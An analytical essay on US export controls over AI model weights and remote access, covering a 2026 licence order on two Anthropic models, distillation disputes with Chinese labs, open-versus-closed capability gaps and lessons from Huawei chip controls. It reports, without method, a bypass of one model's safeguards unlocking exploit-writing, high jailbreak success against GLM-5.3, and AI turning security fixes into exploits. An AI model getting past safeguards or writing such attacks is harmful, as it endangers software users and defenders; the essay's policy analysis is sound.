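Microsoft needed American export licences to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025 the US government introduced a similar requirement for the weights of the largest closed models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 the government turned to other export powers to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models over the internet. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and their legal basis is doubtful.

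### The first control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls on civilian technology and keeps a numbered list of controlled items. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 for model weights. Companies would need a licence to send weights covered by that entry anywhere in the world, unless an exception applied (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025).

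Export classification 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's ability. The threshold was about twice what the most advanced models had used at the time, so no existing model needed a licence.

Engineers estimate the operations in a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

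The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the training program performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

which is above the threshold. If the developer stopped after 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵. The model would then need no licence, although it might be almost as capable.

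A larger file does not necessarily mean more operations, because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the formula. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations for the same 40 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the threshold.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving about every eight months, two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and not need a licence.

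### Exemptions for open and weaker models

The rule exempted open-weight models, for which a licence would achieve little because anyone can download the file. It also exempted any closed model whose training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced open-weight model. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the 500-billion-parameter model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would be exempt.

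This exemption limited the control to abilities that foreigners could not already get for free. But its wording also let competitors change which models needed a licence. A Chinese laboratory, for example, could have freed American developers from the requirement by publishing a strong enough model.

A developer might also train an open model further and keep the improved version closed. The rule covered the closed version only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of the total. For an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, another 5 × 10²⁵ would be 20% of the total, so the new version would be exempt. Another 10²⁶ would be a third of the total, so the developer would need a licence.

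### Country groups and data centre security

BIS sorted countries into three groups. For weights, the most important question was where the receiving company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters.

| Group | Members | Sending controlled weights to a company based there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence, if the company keeps them outside group 3 in a facility that meets the security conditions |
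| 2 | All other countries, such as India, Poland and the UAE | Licence needed, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 3 | Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Iran and Russia | Licence needed, which BIS would normally refuse |

Under these rules Microsoft could have kept controlled weights in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but the Emirati company G42 would have needed one even for a data centre in London. France applies the same kind of ownership test to cloud companies. The US test divided the EU, because a French host could have received an American model's weights under the exception, while a Polish host would probably have been refused a licence.

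The security conditions applied to the building where the company stored the weights. They covered basic protection of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and personnel checks. Companies had until January 2026 to comply, a year after BIS published the rule. The conditions dealt with theft, which an ownership test alone cannot prevent.

BIS also claimed control over some model weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips. A French developer that trained a large closed model on such chips in Paris would have needed American permission to send the weights to a company in Brazil. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extends this claim to fine-tuned or compressed foreign versions.

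The rule was meant to stop foreign companies from renting American computing power to train their own large models. BIS warned cloud providers that they might be helping a customer break the law if the customer took the resulting weights to a restricted country. The rule did not require a licence for answering a foreign user's prompts.

### The end of the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

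The announcement did not repeal the rule, which remained in place but unenforced for more than a year. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on 31 May 2026, BIS still described its policy as non-enforcement. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to decide for themselves how much legal risk to accept.

BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that BIS has since formally repealed the diffusion rule. The repeal appears to be part of a chip regulation that took effect on 19 November. If the repeal covers the whole diffusion rule, the United States no longer has a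 general licence requirement for model weights.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The government's later controls on Anthropic came in private letters to the company, not a published regulation.

- 2 June: President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI. S&P Global (2026) reports that it directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework, in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.
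- 9 June: Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June: Anthropic receives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. and disables both models worldwide, as Cyber Security News (2026) reports in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.
- 26 June: In a second letter, Lutnick lets a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remains blocked.
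- 30 June: In a third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick removes the licence requirement for both models.

The first letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation not incorporated there. Anthropic could legally have continued to serve Americans, but it could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone.

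Officials acted after someone reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method was said to give users the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write programs that exploit them. Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had alerted the government. The Wall Street Journal identified the source as Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would not confirm this when a House committee asked him in July. He said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

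The 26 June exemption covered the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They could use the model to find flaws in their own systems, while the public still had no access.

The government has disclosed little about its conditions for lifting the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials had evaluated the risk of diversion (the model reaching unintended users) and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. In his second letter, he also noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this involved. A competitor that received a similar order would not know what it had to promise to have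 it lifted.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on section 744.22(b) of the BIS regulations, which allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

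Commentators also considered whether the order rested on 4E091, the diffusion rule's classification number for model weights. Mayer Brown and Cyber Security News name only section 4817 and section 744.22 as the letter's legal grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers 4E091 an unlikely basis because the administration had already abandoned the diffusion rule. 4E091 would also have suited the order poorly, since 4E091 controlled the weights and Lutnick wanted to control who could use the models.

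The military intelligence regulation concerns only a limited set of countries, whereas the order also covered a Canadian programmer and a Japanese hospital. The government could argue that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese officer can open an account through a company in Canada. That is a good reason to check foreign customers more carefully, but it does not explain why the risk was unacceptable for all of them.

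Section 4817 raises a procedural problem. Four House members from both parties asked Commerce whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They said the Act requires both before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. That may be true of letters under the military intelligence regulation, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires.

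### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law covers more than shipping goods abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, this counts as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". A deemed export occurs when someone "releases" the technology, meaning they reveal it to a foreign person.

Giving a foreign employee direct access to model weights is probably a release, since the employee could then copy or study them. A customer who types a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's structure. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access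 to a technology does not count as a release.

The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign laboratory acquire some of a model's abilities through remote access alone. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds this reply unconvincing because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. They exclude the machine-readable version of a program from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing that version a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer a release. Distillation also takes many prompts, so it is a better reason to limit heavy use than to ban a single prompt.

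Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating particular answers as exports. If a model explained how to make a controlled item, the answer might be controlled technology, and the provider would clearly have released it to the user. This theory fits concerns about misuse better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, even for harmless uses.

### The security case and the objections

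A model that finds unknown flaws could help a foreign intelligence service break into many networks before their owners could repair them. Mayer Brown, which doubts parts of the legal argument, accepts that public reports of the models' abilities gave the government's finding of risk a factual basis. Acting quickly also gave attackers less time to use the model. Publishing a proposed rule and waiting for comments would have alerted them to the weakness while they could still exploit it.

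Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The House members asked whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard. Kessler told Congress that CAISI, another part of his department, assesses the risks of frontier models. The government has not published an evaluation that settles the disagreement over Fable 5. If Anthropic was right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers while depriving defenders of a useful tool.

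Lutnick's critics also objected to the lack of notice. An is-informed letter is confidential, so the company that receives it may be the only one that knows the rule exists. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly made major policy this way. Britain's telecom law offers a better balance because it lets ministers skip consultation and withhold their reasons only when national security requires it. A similar American law could let officials block a model immediately and then require them to justify the decision within a few days.

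The treatment of foreign staff was harder to defend. The diffusion rule had exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or its 18 partner countries. The June letter did not exempt them, so Anthropic would have needed a licence for a British engineer in San Francisco to work on the models. The risk that a recruited insider will steal the weights is some reason to restrict employees' access, but foreign intelligence services can also recruit Americans. Software that prevents anyone from copying the weights would protect them better than a nationality rule, without excluding people the company needs to fix the fault that worried the government.

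### A lawsuit and a bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of Legion's developers work in Canada (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion says it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026).

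Legion also argues that a model's answers are "informational materials". To protect the exchange of books, films and ideas, Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict such materials. The argument is weaker against an order based on the Export Control Reform Act, which is a separate law. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide there is nothing left to rule on. In that case, the next company to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

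Congress could settle part of the question through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise companies that provide it without a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and by mid-November it had still passed only the House.

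The bill's sponsors wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Sen. McCormick's office (2025) argued for the bill that December on the ground that BIS cannot require a licence for such remote use. That makes it difficult for the government to claim that it already had this power over Anthropic's models in June 2026. The bill would not resolve every objection to the June order, because it applies only to items under export control and BIS would still have to show that a model is such an item.

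### Releases to trusted partners

Since June, developers have had a voluntary way to release powerful models in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI had shown the government the model's capabilities before the launch. The company called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future models.

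A staged release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. It also lets the government test the safeguards before millions of people depend on the product. But everyone outside the early-access list has to wait. A small company like Legion is unlikely to be chosen early, so larger competitors may gain an advantage by getting the best models first.

The framework is voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to take part. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation necessarily brought more security. As of early December 2026, no binding release rule appears to have followed.

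Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and then publish a temporary control on all models that have them. Developers could check their own models before release, and the same test would apply to every company.

### China's proposed limits on downloads

China has reportedly considered restricting the weights while leaving remote access open, which is almost the reverse of the June order. Sharma cites reports that the government may limit exports of Chinese laboratories' most advanced weights. Under the approach officials have reportedly discussed since June 2026, foreigners could no longer download these weights but could still use the models through hosted services. No such rule appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, after the talks had reportedly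 begun.

China could enforce such a rule fairly easily, because only a few laboratories there produce these models. The laboratories would have to stop publishing their best weights even within China, because anyone there who had the file could send it abroad. Models that are already public would remain available.

The change would again expose foreign customers to the risks of relying on Huawei. An American insurer that now runs a Chinese model on its own machines would have to send its customers' letters to a Chinese host to use the newest version. China would gain control over its technology but might lose customers who chose its models because they could keep a copy.

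### Licensing the file, the host or the user

A government can require permission for a transfer of the weights, for the company that runs the model, or for each person who uses it. American measures since 2025 include an example of each, although the example for companies concerns chips.

| | The file | The host | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Diffusion rule | Chip regulation of November 2026 | June 2026 order |
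| What it can stop | A developer's sale or transfer of weights to a distrusted company | Poor security at a data centre, and service to banned customers | Use of the model by people the government distrusts |
| What it misses | Theft, and misuse through remote access | A dishonest host, or seizure by the state where it operates | Borrowed accounts, false identities and theft |
| How a government enforces it | Checks on a few developers and their transfers | Inspections, customer records and refusal of more chips | Identity checks by the provider |
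| Who bears the burden | Developers, and hosts in countries outside the favoured group | Cloud companies and their foreign customers | Every user, including Americans who must prove their status |

Like the Huawei bans, export licensing for model weights has the advantage that a government has to supervise only a few large companies. It also applies at the right time, before the weights leave the developer's control. But a licence requirement does not stop someone from stealing the weights, so the diffusion rule's security conditions were at least as important as its list of countries.

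Licensing the host lets a government keep some influence after the transfer. The November chip regulation, for example, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The regulation controls how the data centre uses its chips, so BIS does not have to argue that remote access is itself an export.

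Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres therefore have to investigate who owns their customers. The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Lutnick sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS used an emergency procedure to issue the regulation without first asking for comments, but it published all 132 pages. Companies can read what they have to do, which was not possible with the June letter.

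A host licence for weights could follow the January 2026 chip rule, in which BIS requires the company receiving the chips to screen its remote users, and the applicant to list those connected to China, Russia and six other places. A licence for weights could add the diffusion rule's security conditions. As in the UAE, the government could punish a broken promise by refusing to license the next model or the next shipment of chips.

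Licensing individual users is the only one of the three options that directly addresses misuse through remote access, but it is hard to do accurately. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 work for hostile intelligence services. An identity check that catches 90% of them would still miss 100. If it also wrongly rejected 1% of everyone else, about 100,000 legitimate customers would lose access. The provider can reduce both errors by also monitoring what customers do, since a request to break into a power company's network is better evidence of misuse than a customer's passport.

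Because of these errors, checks on users make the most sense for a few dangerous abilities. A provider could give everyone a model that refuses to write attack software and reserve the unrestricted version for vetted security teams, much as Anthropic originally intended with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That arrangement depends on safeguards that users can't get around, and doubts about Fable 5's safeguards led to the June order.

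For closed weights hosted abroad, it seems most workable to license the transfer and set conditions on the host. This concentrates the checks on a few companies and does not require a developer to know every user's nationality. But it could conflict with the EU's proposed cloud rules. If the US government demanded a list of the people using an American model in a European interior ministry, a host that complied could lose the recognition it needs to serve that ministry.

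## Whether denial works when substitutes exist

Export licensing can keep a product from a foreign buyer, but the buyer may find a substitute or learn to make one. When the United States cut Huawei off from advanced chips, the company needed about three years to return with a Chinese-made phone chip. Substitutes for the best AI models arrive faster. In 2026, open-weight models have typically matched closed ones within two to seven months.

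### How American law reached foreign chips

In May 2019 the United States added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List, but a temporary licence let American companies keep supporting existing networks and phones until August 2020.

The listing left a large gap, because it covered goods made abroad only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of their value. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed phone chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. They contained few American parts, so TSMC could keep delivering them.

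In May 2020 the department closed much of this gap with a foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign product because of the tools used to make it. For a Huawei phone chip it worked like this:

1. HiSilicon designs the chip in China.
2. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, partly with American machines.
3. American law treats the chip as the "direct product" of those machines.
4. TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip to Huawei, even though neither company is American.

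TSMC had a strong reason to obey, since it could not run its factories without American machines, software and spare parts.

The May rule, which led Britain to give up its cap on Huawei equipment, covered only chips that Huawei and its listed affiliates had designed, so Huawei could still buy standard chips from designers such as Taiwan's MediaTek. In August 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to any chip made with the listed American tools if Huawei was a party to the sale or the chip was going into a Huawei product. TSMC's deliveries stopped in mid-September.

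The department still approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for sales to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, according to documents that Congress released in 2021. Suppliers may ship less than a licence permits, so this figure is an upper limit on actual sales. Officials were more willing to license older technology, and Huawei went on selling phones with American 4G chips. In 2024 the department revoked some of the remaining licences, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm.

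### What the controls did to Huawei

Huawei's phone business suffered most. The company shipped 240 million phones in 2019, and analysts estimate it shipped about 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough parts for it. Huawei's annual reports show total revenue falling 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, while revenue from phones and other consumer products halved.

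Huawei's sales to network operators fell by only 7% in 2021. Base stations need far fewer chips than phones do, and Huawei had stockpiled chips before the deadline. The controls therefore did the least damage to its network business, where the dispute had started.

Huawei had also prepared substitutes long before 2019. RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions* traces this "spare tyre" strategy to 2003, when Huawei failed to sell itself to the American company Motorola. Huawei founded HiSilicon the next year and began work on its own operating system in 2012. One month before the Entity List decision, it set up an investment company that has since bought stakes in more than 60 Chinese semiconductor firms.

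In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The chip was good enough to sell, but SMIC's 7-nanometre process was a generation behind the denser and more efficient 5-nanometre process that TSMC had used for Huawei's 2020 phone chip, before the ban. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, close to its 2020 peak.

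Huawei is still the largest network equipment vendor in 2026, and is now the main Chinese challenger to Nvidia in AI chips. In September 2025 it announced four AI chips for the following three years. RUSI reports that its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants to work with 2,000 Chinese companies to make 70% of the supply chain self-sufficient by 2028. These are goals, and China still has much less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

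### Bought time or a paid-for rival

Supporters of the controls can point to the lost phone sales, the older manufacturing process and China's small share of computing power. Without the rules, TSMC could have made Huawei's AI chips in the same factories as Nvidia's. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's AI processors, apparently obtained through another company. That was a failure of enforcement, but it also suggests Huawei still preferred the foreign product to the domestic one.

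Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers their best customer. Before 2020, Huawei had little reason to buy SMIC's inferior chips. Once it had no choice, its orders, engineers and investments helped Chinese suppliers improve. Enforcement also became harder as the network of companies linked to Huawei grew. RUSI counts about 160 listed entities with links to Huawei by October 2025, up from 69 in May 2019, and warns that when the United States lists one company, another can take over its work.

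The controls made China's effort to produce its own chips urgent and gave it a guaranteed market. They could not have created the ambition, since HiSilicon and the government's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, are both older than the Entity List decision. The evidence suggests that the controls delayed China's advanced chips by several years but left its chip industry stronger afterwards. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the United States did with the time. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

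Controls on weights would probably delay rivals for less time than controls on chips. Huawei needed new chips for every phone, so blocked deliveries left it running down its stockpile, whereas an AI company can use one copy of a weight file indefinitely. Chip manufacturing also depends on machines that only a few companies can build and rivals cannot quickly copy. A rival AI developer with enough chips can train its own model, and can speed up the work by learning from the restricted model's outputs.

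### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Suppose both models have to predict the next word of a sentence and consider three candidates:

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student's probabilities | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The training program measures how far apart they are with the cross-entropy, where *t* is the teacher's probability for a word and *s* is the student's:

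loss = −Σ *t* ln *s*

The loss here is about 0.99. It would be 0.80, the lowest possible value, if the student matched the teacher exactly, so the program adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

A company can distil a competitor's model without access to its weights. The company usually sees only the text of the model's answers, but it can collect worked solutions and train its own model on them like any other text. It can also use the competitor's model to grade its own model's attempts.

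Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and the White House accepts this use. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The dispute is about permission and the scale of the copying.

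### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy office worker might reach in a few months, so a limit on each account's use would have caught few of them. To catch the rest, Anthropic would have had to notice that the accounts were acting together.

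If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the three companies collected 16 billion tokens in all, about 0.04% of the 40 trillion that a large model may train on. Distillation on this scale could not replace the main training run, but it could matter a lot in the later stages, when a developer uses a small amount of excellent material to teach a model to reason, write programs or use tools.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the American National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to CyberScoop, the advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Associated Press (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

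Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) summarises the agencies' charges against each company. They say DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since late 2024 and used the results to train R1, which would make its claims about R1's tiny computing needs false. They also say Moonshot used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Anthropic's Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

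### China's reply and the dispute over causes

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge against Moonshot and argued that developers in both countries widely use distillation, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second point is true, but it does not address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Fudan University in Shanghai has published an analysis that treats the accusations as the start of a new round of American technology controls.

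A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A company that opens false accounts breaks its contract with the provider, but that is much less serious than stealing a weight file.

People who accept that distillation happened still disagree about how much of China's AI progress it explains. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it part of the reason for that rapid progress, according to Just Security. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with good work on data, algorithms and model design. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

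The dates for Kimi K3 support the more modest view. The June export order took Fable 5 offline from three days after its launch until the end of the month. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless it had earlier access, Moonshot had under three weeks to collect and use Fable 5's answers. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one. Moonshot might have used answers from older Claude models over a longer period.

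Kratsios has suggested that models built through distillation may not keep their abilities as American companies get better at blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should grow once the blocking works. It is not yet clear whether this is happening, partly because outsiders cannot tell how much distillation continues.

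### Measuring the gap

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, provides the most recent measurement, using an index that combines many tests on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

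The gap therefore grows every day until the next open release shortens it, so a measurement taken on a release day will be smaller than the average. Epoch AI, an American research group, avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. To allow for chance in the test scores, it recalculates each model's score many times from random selections of the results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. This test is generous to open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose from four months to six.

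Other studies look at particular abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 70 short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a newer cyber comparison but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates 9 public benchmarks from 8 private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

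| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, models released up to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
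| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The true gap is probably longer than the headline figures. Open models do worse on private tests, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and Epoch's general index can also omit stronger, unreleased models from the leading American companies.

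Substitutes also get cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid 28 cents at DeepSeek's list price for V4-Pro, which had similar scores on short tasks and came out five months later. The equivalent drop with GLM-5.2 was smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12. Substitutes also come to need less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less before. A control that depends on watching large data centres would miss someone who runs such a model at home.

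### The most that a weight control can delay

Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 January, and an equally capable open-weight model appears *L* months later. Without any protection, a foreign intelligence service would have stolen the closed model's weights after *t* months. Perfect protection then delays the service by

*L* − *t* months

or not at all if *t* is larger than *L*. With Epoch's average gap of four months, the results are:

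| When the theft would have happened | Delay from perfect protection |
|---|---|
| On release day | 4 months |
| After 3 months | 1 month |
| After 5 months | None |

Another model matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index 64 days after its release, so protecting Fable 5.1's weights could have delayed anyone by about two months at most. A real control would cause a shorter delay, because some thieves would succeed anyway.

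The maximum delay is longer if thieves could have stolen the model before its release. A developer that finishes a model in November and tests it until January has to guard it for two extra months, which raises the maximum delay in the example from four months to six. Models with equal scores on a general index can also differ in specific abilities. Someone who wants a model for hacking might have to wait six or seven months for a substitute, even if the general gap is three months.

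The calculation also covers only one model at a time. If developers protect each new model equally well, a rival that depends on open models stays four months behind for as long as open models do. That lead may be significant in a fast-moving field. Huawei's phones similarly remained a manufacturing generation behind even after the company found a substitute.

The Chinese government may not need an open model as a substitute, because it can presumably use Chinese companies' best models before they publish the weights, or even if they never do. The date of an open release matters much more to a criminal group or a small country without its own developer.

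### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of a useful short delay. In April 2026 it gave only selected defenders access to the model, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how the two models compare, but Epoch's cyber index also gives them similar scores, 165 for Mythos Preview and 160 for GLM-5.3.

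If someone had stolen and published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, defenders would have had no head start. How much a head start is worth depends on how fast they can repair what they find. Suppose they know of 10,000 flaws and can fix 50 a day:

| Head start | Flaws fixed | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 3,200 | 6,800 |
| 150 days | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 200 days | 10,000 | 0 |

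At this invented rate, each extra month protects 1,500 more programs or components. If the maintainers could fix only 10 flaws a day, even the 200-day head start would leave 8,000 unfixed. Funding maintainers would then do more good than another month of secrecy.

A fix also has to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered in an update. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Published fixes can therefore help attackers until users have installed them. Software makers can reduce this danger by delivering updates sooner, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to install them.

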